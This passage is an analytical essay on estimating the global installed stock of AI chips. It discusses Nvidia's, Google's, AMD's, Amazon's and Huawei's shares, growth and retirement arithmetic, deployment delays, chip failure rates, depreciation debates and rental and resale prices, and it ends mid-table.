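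SemiAnalysis's and Bernstein's estimates for Huawei differ by 15% in the number of chips but by 42% in computing power. Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025 is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, which excludes both Bernstein's figure and the Commerce Department's. In a note to its January table, Epoch AI warns readers not to take the Huawei unit ranges "too literally". The disagreement has little effect on estimates of world shares but is large relative to China's own production. Huawei supplied about 4% of the computing power sold worldwide in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate and 3% by Bernstein's.

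Cambricon has a published count of 117,436 chips sold in 2025, but their specifications are less certain. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips meant for devices outside data centres and counts the remaining 110,000 or so at 0.26 H100e each, for a total of about 29,000 H100e.

### Which comparisons survive the error ranges

Epoch AI calculates the ranges for Nvidia, Google and AMD by simulation. A program draws a random value for each uncertain input, such as a price or a margin, calculates the number of chips, and repeats the process many times. The 90% interval contains 90% of the results. Intervals usually span a factor of two, but some are much narrower or wider. For the H100 and H200 in the third quarter of 2024, the range is 676,000 to 930,000 chips, a factor of 1.4. For Google's v6e, which had just entered production, it is 16,000 to 72,000, a factor of more than four.

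In the January table, Nvidia keeps its lead in computing power that quarter even under unfavorable assumptions. If every Nvidia chip model was at the bottom of its range and every Google, AMD and Huawei model at the top, Nvidia had 51% of the computing power instead of 61%, still two and a half times as much as Google. Amazon's figures have no range and are left unchanged, which lowers Nvidia's share because they later proved too high. In the opposite case, with Nvidia at the top and the others at the bottom, Nvidia had 71%. Both cases are extreme, because independent errors are rarely all in the same direction.

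Nvidia's lead in spending is safer still. Doubling Google's bill for the quarter would lower Nvidia's share only from 80% to 74%.

The order of the companies behind Nvidia is much less certain. In the January data for that quarter, Google had 183,000 H100e, AMD 169,000 and Amazon 132,000. If every chip model is set to the low or high end of its range, Google had between 104,000 and 280,000 and AMD between 133,000 and 213,000, so either could have been second. After Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI cut its estimate of 2024 Trainium2 deliveries from 500,000 chips in January to about 300,000. If Amazon received them evenly through the year, it had between 60,000 and 100,000 H100e in the quarter, including its older chips, and was clearly behind AMD.

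Comparisons over time are more reliable when the same error affects both dates. If Broadcom's true margin is lower than assumed in every year, Google's chip counts are too low throughout, but the estimated growth in its share is still roughly right. A mistake about which TPU models Google bought does not cancel out like this. Google's share of computing power rose from 13% to 20% between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, and the January revision shows that changed assumptions, mostly about models, can move a share of that size by four or five points. The rise is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

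The intervals also leave out chips that Epoch AI does not track, such as those designed by Meta, Microsoft and startups like Cerebras. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, though most were probably models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Epoch AI thinks all the missing chips probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. If they made up the full 10%, Nvidia's share would fall from 61% to 55%.

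## From yearly sales to an operating stock

Yearly sales turn into an installed stock by addition. The chips delivered this year join the chips already in place, minus those that left service during the year:

stock at the end of this year = this year's additions + (1 − d) × stock at the end of last year

Here d is the retirement rate, the fraction of the stock that leaves service in a year. Epoch AI effectively sets d to zero. In 2025, additions of about 13 million H100e raised the stock from just under 7 million to about 20 million.

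### How much of the stock is new

Suppose additions are multiplied by the same number, G, every year, and that this has gone on long enough for the stock to grow at the same rate. Last year's stock is then this year's divided by G. After retirements, a fraction (1 − d)/G of this year's stock is old, and the rest is new:

new fraction of the stock = 1 − (1 − d)/G

If the stock grows 2.5-fold in a year (G = 2.5) and nothing is retired, the year's additions make up 60% of the stock, compared with 17% if G is 1.2. The retirement rate matters much less when growth is fast. If a tenth of the stock retired each year, the share of new additions would rise only from 60% to 64% at the faster rate, but from 17% to 25% at the slower one.

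The best public estimate of the current value of G is 2.5, which Epoch AI reported in October 2026. Its January estimate was higher, at 3.3 with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, because it fitted one trend to the whole period from 2022 and so included the surge of 2023, when growth was sixfold. At that rate, five-sixths of a stock would be less than a year old. Growth of 2.5-fold is closer to the longer record, as Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. That was fast enough that a chip generation typically fell below half of the total around four years after its introduction.

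Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the fiscal quarter that ended in July 2026.

Spending gives a rough idea of where G could go. The hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year, and computing power per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year, according to Epoch AI. Multiplying the two growth factors gives a G of about 2.2. If spending on chips stopped growing but the chips kept improving, G would fall to about 1.3, and in the long run less than a quarter of the stock would be new each year. A G of 1.2 is therefore close to what flat budgets would produce.

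The stock would take years to reach that state, because right after a slowdown most of it still dates from the last years of fast growth. If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and 1.2-fold a year from then on, the chips added in 2026 would make up 62% of the stock at the end of that year. The share added in the latest year would fall to 43% in 2027 and 26% in 2030, still well above the 17% that the formula gives for steady growth.

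### How fast a change in sales reaches the stock

A seller's share of the stock is the average of its share of this year's sales and its share of last year's stock, weighted by the new and old fractions. For example, a seller that had 90% of all sales for many years has 90% of the stock. If its share of new sales then drops to 60% and stays there, at a G of 2.5 its share of the stock is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 90%, or 72%, after one year and 65% after two. At a G of 1.2, its share is 85% after one year and 81% after two.

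The gap between the seller's share of the stock and its share of sales is multiplied by (1 − d)/G every year. With no retirements, the gap halves each time the stock doubles.

| Growth factor (G) | New fraction of the stock | Share of the stock after one year | After two years | Time for the gap to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 65% | 61% | 5 months |
| 3.3 | 70% | 69% | 63% | 7 months |
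| 2.5 | 60% | 72% | 65% | 9 months |
| 1.5 | 33% | 80% | 73% | 21 months |
| 1.2 | 17% | 85% | 81% | 3.8 years |

By the same arithmetic, a designer that goes from nothing to 30% of sales has 18% of the stock after one year and 25% after two if G is 2.5. If G is 1.2, it has 5% after one year and 9% after two.

### Designers' shares measured both ways

Epoch AI's quarterly table, published in January 2026, has enough detail to compare the two measures for real companies. The figures below are shares of computing power, measured in H100e. "All sales to date" means every chip in the table up to the end of that quarter, which equals the installed stock if no chips have been retired. Some columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

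| Designer | Sales in Q3 2024 | All sales to date, Q3 2024 | Sales in Q3 2025 | All sales to date, Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61% | 69% | 61% | 64% |
| Google | 13% | 13% | 20% | 17% |
| Amazon | 10% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| AMD | 12% | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| Huawei | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Nvidia's share of quarterly sales was the same at both dates, but its share of the accumulated total fell from 69% to 64%. The four quarters to September 2025 added 70% of all the computing power in the table, and Nvidia had 62% of those additions. Weighting 62% by 0.7 and the earlier 69% by 0.3 gives 64%.

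Google's share rose by seven points in quarterly sales but only four in the accumulated total, as one would expect when a company's share of sales is rising. AMD's share of quarterly sales fell by more than half while its share of the total barely changed, because its sales were unusually strong in the third quarter of 2024. About a quarter of the computing power it sold that quarter came from the MI300A, a chip designed more for scientific computing than for AI. Epoch AI believes that most of the 44,500 MI300As in the El Capitan supercomputer were delivered in that quarter and the one before. Without the MI300A, AMD's share of the quarter's sales would have been under 10%. A single large customer can therefore change a quarterly share by several points, but it has much less effect on the share of the accumulated total.

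Nvidia's 69% is too high, however, because the table's data start in the first quarter of 2022 for Nvidia, in the last quarter of 2022 for Google, and only in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Nvidia therefore has 87% of the 1.57 million H100e recorded before 2024, and Google has 13%. If the count starts in January 2024, when the table has data for all five designers, Nvidia's share of the accumulated total in September 2024 is 61%, the same as its share of that quarter's sales. The whole eight-point difference comes from the earlier years, which lack data for three of the five companies.

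How much of the gap would remain with complete data depends on what those three companies sold before 2024. Epoch AI made no correction, reasoning that they accounted for less than 10% of chip production as of the first quarter of 2024 and probably for less in earlier years. They have 9% of the accumulated total at that date in its table, but only because their earlier sales count as zero. They have 25% of the computing power sold in that quarter alone, though the January estimate for Amazon inflates this figure. Nvidia's accumulated share in September 2024 would be 67% if the three companies had supplied 10% of all computing power sold before 2024, and 63% if they had supplied 25%. Nvidia probably had a larger share of the stock than of sales at that point, by somewhere between two and eight points.

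Growth has since made this problem much smaller. Chips from before 2024 made up 32% of the recorded total in September 2024 and under 10% a year later. Leaving them out lowers Nvidia's accumulated share in September 2025 only from 64% to 62%.

By then the overcount of Amazon's chips, which Epoch AI corrected in March 2026, mattered more. The correction cuts the number of Trainium2 chips delivered by September 2025 from the January table's 1.9 million to roughly 1 million, which lowers the accumulated total from 16.5 million to 15.9 million H100e. With the corrected figures, Nvidia has 64% of the quarter's sales and 67% of the total, and Amazon's share of the total drops from 9% to under 6%.

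Voronoi's shipment figures extend the comparison to the end of 2025. Adding the last quarter's sales to the corrected total brings the stock to 20.4 million H100e, of which Nvidia accounted for 67% and Google for 18%. Nvidia's share of that quarter's sales was 65.5%, close to its share of the stock, while Google's was 22%, four points above its share of the stock.

The January table's rows for the last quarter of 2025 are incomplete. They stop on 26 October for Nvidia and 2 November for Google, when the fiscal quarters of Nvidia and Google's supplier Broadcom ended, but they cover the full three months for Amazon and Huawei. They omit AMD. Treating these rows as a complete quarter would make Nvidia's share of sales appear to fall from 61% to 47%. Its accumulated share would fall only from 64% to 63%, because that share also counts 16.5 million H100e of earlier sales.

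### Sold but not yet running

A chip may not start running until weeks or months after delivery. If the typical delay between sale and operation is known, today's operating stock is about equal to the total sold as of that many weeks or months ago. Epoch AI uses this method to estimate that 16 million or 12 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025.

The effect of a delay depends on growth:

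running fraction = 1 ÷ G^(delay in years)

If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year (G = 2.5), 80% of delivered chips are running when the delay between delivery and operation is one quarter, and 63% when it is two quarters. With G at 1.2, the shares are 96% and 91%. Millions of new accelerators are idle mostly because so many of the world's accelerators are new. The stock grew more than 2.5-fold in 2025, so the two-quarter figure was nearer 60%.

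The delay has two main parts, server assembly and installation. Nvidia and other designers book revenue when they hand over the hardware, often to a server maker instead of the data-centre owner, so a chip can count as sold before the cloud company that will run it receives it. Installation then involves racks, cables, cooling and testing. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, disclosed in May 2025 that it needed about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Neither figure includes the time a chip spends with a server maker before it reaches CoreWeave.

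Some delays hit the whole industry at once. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), many racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips overheated in early 2025, and cloud companies that had already received them could not use them for months. Blackwell chips, most of which Nvidia sold in such racks, made up nearly half of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2025, so the operating stock must have fallen unusually far behind sales that spring. Waiting for electricity has the same effect, because installed servers add nothing to the operating stock until the site has enough power to run them.

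Epoch AI argues that such bottlenecks would reduce sales if they lasted, because buyers would eventually stop ordering chips they cannot plug in. On this argument, strong sales now are evidence that installation went reasonably well in the recent past. The reasoning seems sound for older chips but is weakest for the newest ones, where the uncertainty is greatest, because buyers may stockpile for a while to secure their place in the queue. At a G of 2.5, the last two quarters' sales are more than a third of everything ever sold.

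There is little direct evidence on the delay before chips start running, and Epoch AI uses a range of half a quarter to two quarters, with a middle value of about one quarter. It estimates that at the end of 2025 Google was running 69% of the computing power it owned and Meta was running 74%. Google's share is lower mainly because its fleet grew faster that year, to about 3.7 times its earlier size, compared with 2.8 times for Meta. The delay also affects estimates of how much of the world's computing power each developer uses.

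Delays vary between chips, so the operating stock is somewhat larger than the average delay implies. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest go straight into service. With G at 2.5, 60% of all chips sold would be running. Applying a one-year delay to every chip would give 40%, and applying the average delay of eight months would give 54%. The error is small for more ordinary variation. If half the chips started at once and half took two quarters, 82% would be running, against 80% if every chip took one quarter.

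Designers' shares hardly change if all chips take equally long to start running. On the January figures, Nvidia had 64% of the computing power running at the end of 2025 if the delay was one quarter, and 66% if it was two. Unequal delays matter more: if Nvidia's chips took two quarters and everyone else's took one, Nvidia's share would be about 58%. Such a difference is unlikely for the end of 2025, because Epoch AI knows of no problem with Nvidia's later racks comparable to the overheating early that year, but it is a real possibility for the middle of 2025.

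The available counts for Amazon and Huawei come from a company statement and outside analysts, not from revenue, so they may already exclude some idle chips. Adjusting them for the delay before chips start running could subtract the same idle chips twice.

### Fiscal quarters

Companies' fiscal calendars add a smaller timing error. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about four weeks after the calendar quarter, and Broadcom's, which underlie the TPU estimates, end about five weeks after it.

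Epoch AI assumes that sales are even within each fiscal quarter, which is slightly wrong when sales are growing. It puts 71% of sales for the quarter to January 2025 in 2024, but the right figure would be 69% if sales were growing 2.5-fold a year throughout. The difference is about half a percent of the accumulated stock, which is negligible beside the uncertainty about prices or delays. Comparing companies at different dates causes a larger error. The stock currently grows about 8% a month, so comparing Nvidia's total for late October with other companies' totals for the end of September gives Nvidia almost a month of extra growth.

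### Checking the total against buildings

Large AI data centres are hard to hide, so researchers can estimate the operating stock from the buildings rather than from chip companies' revenue. Epoch AI does this with satellite images, building and air-quality permits, and company statements. In satellite images, an AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having rows of cooling units with fans, backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation close by.

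The cooling units matter most, because nearly all the electricity that enters the computers leaves as heat. Epoch AI has a statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, that estimates a unit's cooling capacity from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. The next step is to estimate IT power, meaning the electricity that the computing equipment can draw:

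IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure. The model is not always this accurate. Its results have ranged from 77% to 118% of reference values, and Epoch AI expects a typical estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first estimated a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

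To convert a building's power into computing power, the analysts need to know which chips it has. According to Epoch AI's documentation, an H100 uses about 1,450 watts of IT power, including its share of the server and other equipment, and a Blackwell chip uses about 2,090 watts. A building with 100 megawatts of IT power could therefore have about 69,000 H100e if full of H100s, or about 121,000 if full of Blackwells. When no company has said which chips a building has, Epoch AI infers the type from its estimates of what the owner had bought a quarter earlier.

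Data center surveys have quickly come to cover more of the world's AI computing power. *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled* (Cottier, 2026) put the surveyed sites at 5.2 million H100e on 31 March 2026, or 26% of an estimated 20.2 million in operation worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the surveys covered 44% of global AI computing power by 16 September, across 86 sites. The estimate for 3 December was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

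These percentages only partly test the sales data, because the world total in the denominator comes from chip sales. The 20.2 million for March 2026 is almost exactly what the designers had sold by the end of December, one quarter earlier. The chip types assigned to many surveyed buildings also depend on estimated sales and the same one-quarter delay. Only the power estimates are independent of the sales data.

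The surveys set a minimum for the operating stock. If the surveyed sites ever added up to more than the estimated stock, either the sales estimates would be too low or the assumed delay too long, but so far their total is well below it. At the growth rates above, a little over 30 million H100e were probably running in September 2026, so the surveyed 44% came to about 14 million. If the designers had sold only half as much as Epoch AI estimates, there would be barely enough chips to fill the 86 surveyed sites and almost none left for every other data centre. The surveys therefore make a large overestimate of sales unlikely, but they cannot rule out one of 10% or 20%.

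Site surveys also cannot yet show whether the delay is one quarter or two. Epoch AI's site-by-site estimates add up to nearly 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is about 25% of the 16 million implied by a one-quarter delay, or about 33% of the 12 million implied by a two-quarter delay. Either share is possible, because there is no independent estimate of how much the surveys missed.

Surveys also miss a larger share of some companies' chips than of others', which makes them a poor source for market shares. Epoch AI mostly looks for large sites that opened in 2024 or later. Google spreads its chips over many locations, and the eleven surveyed Google sites with chips running at the end of 2025 had about 0.9 million H100e, a little over a quarter of what Epoch AI thinks Google was operating. SpaceX keeps nearly all of its chips at the two Colossus sites in Memphis, both of which the surveys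 include. Its sites had about 15% of the surveyed computing power at the time, but only 3% to 5% of the estimated world total.

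## How long chips stay in the stock

Epoch AI's running total treats every chip it counts as still in service. The site surveys cannot test that assumption, because they mostly target buildings that opened in 2024 or later. Arguments about how long chips last are confusing, partly because people use "depreciation" for three different things: chips breaking, companies spreading a chip's cost over an assumed life in their accounts, and the fall in the price a chip's work can sell for as better chips arrive. The accounting entries don't change the installed stock, which shrinks only when an owner takes a chip out of service because it broke or no longer pays to run.

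### Physical failure

Published failure rates for AI chips range from under 1% a year to more than 10%, mostly because some sources count interrupted jobs and others count dead chips. One widely repeated figure, 9% a year, comes from Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unplanned stoppages, of which 220 came from faulty GPUs (148) or GPU memory (72). At that rate, a year would bring about nine such stoppages for every hundred chips. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, objects that Meta counted interruptions and that a restart clears most memory errors.

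The best public record of replacements comes from Delta, a research supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found 14,821 critical errors in 895 days on Delta's A100s, the Nvidia flagship before the H100. Operators replaced four of those chips. Delta's H100s had 1,821 critical errors in 146 days, and operators replaced two. Zeoli counts 448 A100s and 608 H100s, so operators replaced A100s at a rate of 0.36% a year and H100s at 0.82%.

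Each of Delta's H100s had a critical error about every 49 days on average, and errors on this scale are normal. Belotti and Chang (2025), in *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy*, describe reliability problems at Modal, which rents its GPUs from the large clouds. In the Hacker News comments on the article, one of them put the interval between errors at 50 days for an H100 and 65 days for an A100.

Many of these faults leave the chip usable. *Leto* (2026) separates failures that a restart on the same hardware can fix from those that need a reset, repair or replacement. Restarts fixed 22.7% of the failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. Some of the remaining failures needed only a reset.

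Delta's six replacements are too few to give a precise rate. By the usual statistics for rare events, the true rate could be from 0.1% to 0.9% a year for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Delta's chips were also not used heavily, with utilisation of about 51% for the A100s and 20% for the H100s, which were new. Heavier use may make chips fail sooner, although Zeoli cites one reassuring case from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The lab ran 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100, at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them had a double-bit memory error, which the chip cannot correct by itself.

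In early 2025, Epoch AI subtracted failed chips from an estimate of Nvidia's installed computing power. It assumed that chip lifespans follow a bell curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. It chose five years as a midpoint between two measurements. On Titan, an older supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs, each GPU failed about once every 2.9 years. In the Llama 3 training run, where Epoch AI counted 268 GPU-related failures, each GPU failed about once every nine years. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's surviving chips provided about 4 million H100e. Assuming a mean lifespan of three years lowered the total to about 3 million, and assuming nine years left it at about 4 million.

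Both intervals include failures that a chip can survive, so Epoch AI treats them as lower limits on lifespan. Delta's figures suggest that losses have been small so far. If 0.82% of chips fail permanently each year and the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, permanent failures remove less than 1% of everything sold, because the average chip is about a year old. But Delta's records end before any of its chips grew old, and failure rates could rise with age.

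Broken chips matter more for the computing power a developer can use on a given day. Cui and colleagues estimated that a GPU server on Delta was available 99.5% of the time, and that very large jobs would need 5% to 20% more GPUs than the work requires.

### Accounting lives

A company that buys a server spreads the cost over the server's "useful life", the period for which it expects to use the machine, instead of charging the whole price against that year's profit. Zeoli estimates that an H100, with its share of the server, network and storage, cost about $40,000 in 2023. That is $6,667 a year over six years or $13,333 a year over three, so the longer life produces higher profits in the early years from the same chip.

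Alphabet and Microsoft both lengthened the period over which they depreciate servers from three years to six, and Meta went from three to five and a half, according to *Burry was right about the chips*, a newsletter from February 2026. CoreWeave has used six years since 2023. In early 2025, Amazon cut the period for some of its equipment from six years to five. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, notes that Amazon cited the faster pace of AI technology as a reason, and that Meta lengthened its servers' depreciation period in the same reporting season.

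The public dispute began in late 2025. In October, *Depreciation* (2025), a post on DSHR's Blog, compared AI hardware with bitcoin mining machines, which stayed profitable for about 16 months though miners depreciated them over five years. Soon afterwards Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, accused the hyperscalers of "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

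Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation, according to Blockworks' *Friday charts*. The A100 came out in May 2020, so the oldest were about five and a half years old. Alphabet's head of infrastructure had already said that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully used. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quotes a GPU cloud operator who said his fleet still included GPUs whose cost his company had fully written off. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive.

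These replies are good evidence that chips can run for six years or more, but weaker evidence that most do, because an executive who describes the chips still in service leaves out those the company has already removed. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, also points out that an old chip can work perfectly and still be worth far less than its value in the accounts if new chips do the same work much more cheaply.

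Another defence relies on revenue. According to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*, the analyst Azeem Azhar found that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. But the $21 billion depends on the disputed useful lives. If most of it comes from equipment on six-year schedules, a three-year schedule would nearly double it and turn the surplus into a loss.

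Cooper is not persuaded by Burry, mainly because accounting rules define useful life as how long a particular company expects to keep an asset. Amazon and Meta can therefore both be right about similar servers if they plan to replace them at different times. A company that sells its servers after three years should also subtract the expected resale price from the cost, which narrows the gap in yearly depreciation. Overestimating useful life eventually causes a visible loss. Amazon recorded about $920 million of charges on equipment it retired early.

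Zeoli accepts a six-year life for chips but criticises depreciating them in equal yearly charges. An H100 bought in late 2023 and rented out 70% of the time at market prices would earn about $101,000 over six years after running costs, with half of that coming in the first two years. Equal charges therefore make young fleets look more profitable than old ones. In Zeoli's model, depreciation equals 29% of a fleet's cash earnings when the fleet grows by 75% a year and 40% when it stops growing.

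Accounting lives show how long management expected equipment to last when it set them, so a company that plans for six years probably has no plan to clear out its chips after three. But they don't measure how quickly chips are retired. When Amazon cut its assumed life from six years to five, the number of chips it had didn't change, although its decision to retire some equipment early did remove hardware from its data centres.

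### Rents and resale prices

An owner gains by keeping an old chip as long as it earns more than it costs to run, unless something better could use the same space and electricity. Rental prices are therefore the most direct evidence of a chip's economic life. The October 2026 prices below come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the rest come from Zeoli.

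| Date | Kind of price | One H100 for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Market rate | over $8 |
| Mid-2024 | Spot | $4.77 |
| Early 2025 | Spot | $3.60 |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 |
| September 2026 | Spot | $2.75 |
| October 2026 | Index of actual transactions | $2.74 |
| October 2026 | Median advertised rate | $3.53 |

Spot prices, which are for immediate use, are usually higher than contract prices, so only rows of the same kind are comparable. Spot prices fell by about a quarter between mid-2024 and early 2025. One-year contract prices then rose 38% in the five months to March 2026, close to the 40% in SemiAnalysis' *AI value capture*. Epoch AI estimated that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% during 2026 as of May, probably because of growing demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

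a16z's *Charts of the Week*, citing the data firm Silicon Data, reported that rents for both the H100 and the older A100 rose during the year. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and the chip now rents for $1.02 to $1.58. Zeoli estimates that power and space for an A100 cost about $0.40 an hour, so a six-year-old chip still rents for about two and a half to four times its running cost. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that lasts until 2029.

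The A100 is two generations behind Blackwell and easily earns enough to cover its power, cooling and space. This weakens the doubt in DSHR's Blog (2026) that GPUs more than two generations out of date could do so. The test took place during a shortage, though, and rents could fall again if supply catches up with demand.

Three years of use would have been long enough for the first buyers of the H100 to recover its price, but perhaps not for later buyers. On Zeoli's figures, an H100 bought in late 2023 earned back its $40,000 price in about 17 months. If it had rented for $2.35 an hour from the first day, that would have taken about three years and four months, before interest. Owners who paid that much and expected rents that low need their chips to last well beyond three years, so they have a strong reason to keep them running.

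Running costs leave out what a newer chip could earn in the same place. An owner with spare electricity can run old chips alongside new ones, but an owner without it has to choose. On Epoch AI's power figures, an owner who uses 100 megawatts for H100s instead of Blackwells ends up with about 52,000 fewer H100e. Electricity shortages could push working chips out of service long before their rents fall to $0.40 an hour.

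Resale prices are harder to read. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, collected prices of used cards from eBay and fitted them to a curve:

price after t months = launch price × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

For the 40-gigabyte A100, which cost $12,000 at launch, the fitted values are τ = 61.7 months and β = 4.66. Because β is well above 1, the price falls slowly at first and then quickly. The curve gives 73% of the launch price after four years, 42% after five, and about 16% by March 2026, when the cards sold for around $1,900. By then the V100 had fallen from $10,000 to $60.

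Blockworks reported in July 2026 that the H100 had kept nearly 80% of its original value and that the A100 had kept most of its value too. The H100 claim is plausible, since Cao and colleagues found used H100s at $18,500, about two-thirds of the $28,200 that Epoch AI's model gives as Nvidia's price. The A100 claim conflicts with their paper, in which even the higher of two A100 prices, $5,800, is less than half the launch price. Different versions of the card may explain some of the gap, and Rajgopal warns that so few used AI chips change hands that prices can mislead in either direction. Even if the H100 keeps most of its price after four years, it may not after six, since the A100 also held its value for about four years before falling steeply.

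The available evidence on when owners actually let chips go gives a wide range:

- Cao and colleagues put the usual deployment in a commercial data centre at about three years, in line with warranties.
- At Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, GPUs do intensive work for five to six years and lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).
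- Zeoli notes that the large clouds withdrew the K80 about seven years after its launch, the V100 after eight and the P100 after nine. The chips themselves were often younger, since clouds kept buying a model after its launch.

Counts of research papers that mention a chip are a rougher measure of its use. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that about 15,300 papers will mention A100s in 2026, almost the same as in 2025, while mentions of the V100 fall by 34% and of the P100 by 36%. Papers appear months after the work is done, and the counts mostly reflect academic use because the largest developers publish little of their work.

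A chip that one owner discards may also stay in the world's stock. Cao and colleagues bought 128 used V100s and ran a 70-billion-parameter language model on them for a year. The system would cost $22,000 to build at March 2026 prices, compared with $600,000 for a new server with eight B200s, but the V100 system uses so much more energy per word of output that it makes economic sense only where electricity is cheap. Resale does not change the world total or distort a count based on designers' sales, which includes each chip once, but surveys of data centres may count a resold chip twice. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that second-hand chips were at most a twelfth of the total.

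### When the length of life matters

If nobody retires any chips and the stock grows by the same factor G each year, the share of the stock that is more than T years old is:

older share = 1 ÷ G^T

Chips older than three years make up 6% of the stock when G is 2.5 (1 ÷ 2.5³) and 58% when G is 1.2. The table uses this formula to compare a case where every chip leaves service after exactly three years with one where every chip leaves after six.

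| Yearly growth factor | Older than three years | Older than six years | How much smaller the stock is with a three-year life than with a six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (computing power now) | 6% | 0.4% | 6% |
| 1.7 (spending now) | 20% | 4% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 33% | 37% |

At today's growth rate, assuming that chips last three years rather than six changes the estimated computing power of the stock by about 6%. That is much smaller than the roughly twofold uncertainty in the sales figures for a typical chip. Recent growth has made the share of old chips even smaller than the formula suggests. Designers had sold about 1.7 million H100e before 2024. If the stock grows 2.5-fold in 2026, it will reach about 50 million H100e by the end of the year, and those early chips will be under 4% of it.

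The table assumes that every chip lasts equally long. In practice, lifespans vary, and early losses matter more when much of the stock is new. If lifespans averaged three years but varied as much as in Epoch AI's model, about 14% of the computing power sold would be gone at a G of 2.5.

A stock measured in dollars is more sensitive to how long equipment lasts, because spending grows more slowly than computing power. Hyperscalers' capital spending grows 70% a year, and at that rate 20% of all the money ever spent went on equipment that is now more than three years old. Equipment lifetime therefore matters three times as much when comparing companies' investments by adding up past spending as it does when adding up H100e.

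Shares change only if some holders' chips are older than others'. If every company loses the same fraction of its computing power, every share stays the same. Otherwise:

share after retirements = share before × (fraction of the holder's stock that remains ÷ fraction of the world's stock that remains)

Suppose a company that began buying chips a year ago has 5% of the stock, and then every chip older than three years leaves service. If G is 2.5, the company's share rises to 5.3%. If G is 1.2, it rises to 12%, because more than half of everyone else's computing power has been retired.

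Removing old chips barely changes designers' shares of the stock. Nvidia had 67% at the end of 2025, using the corrected total of 20.4 million H100e. Removing every chip sold before 2024, a harsher assumption than any Burry proposed, lowers that to about 65%, and part of this drop comes from gaps in Epoch AI's early records. Among owners, Google's operating fleet grew 3.7-fold in 2025 and Meta's 2.8-fold, so if neither retired anything, 27% of Google's computing power and 36% of Meta's was more than a year old. Retirements would therefore lower Meta's share more than Google's, but very few of either company's chips were old enough for this to matter.

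Epoch AI ignores retirements, which is reasonable while additions are growing quickly. Suppose additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and then 1.2-fold a year. If chips last three years, ignoring retirements overstates the stock by 16% at the end of 2028 and by 37% at the end of 2029, when the large deliveries of 2026 have gone out of service. If chips last six years, the overstatement is less than 3% at the end of 2030 and reaches 10% only in 2032.

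A cumulative count can mislead much sooner for a single holder that has stopped buying, for example because export rules cut it off from new chips. Three years after its last purchase, the holder has no chips left if chips last three years, but still has everything it bought in its last three years of purchases if they last six. The cumulative count is the same in both cases.

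## Weighting chips of different generations

Retired chips barely change today's totals, partly because old chips have small weights when measured in H100e. An A100 from 2020 counts as about 0.3 H100e, and a B300 from 2025, the strongest Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5, or eight times as much. The B300 would count for only about 3.5 times as much as the A100 if chips were weighted by purchase price, but probably well over 25 times as much if they were weighted by the number of AI agents each can run.

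### Six possible weights

The table gives each chip's weight relative to an H100. GB300 is Nvidia's name for the B300 when it sells the chip in a rack with its own CPUs. The last column uses a made-up example in which an old company has 100,000 H100s and a new one has 50,000 GB300s. It gives the new company's share of their combined stock under each weight.

| Weight | A100 | H20 | H100 | B200 | GB300 | New company's share |
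|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per chip | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
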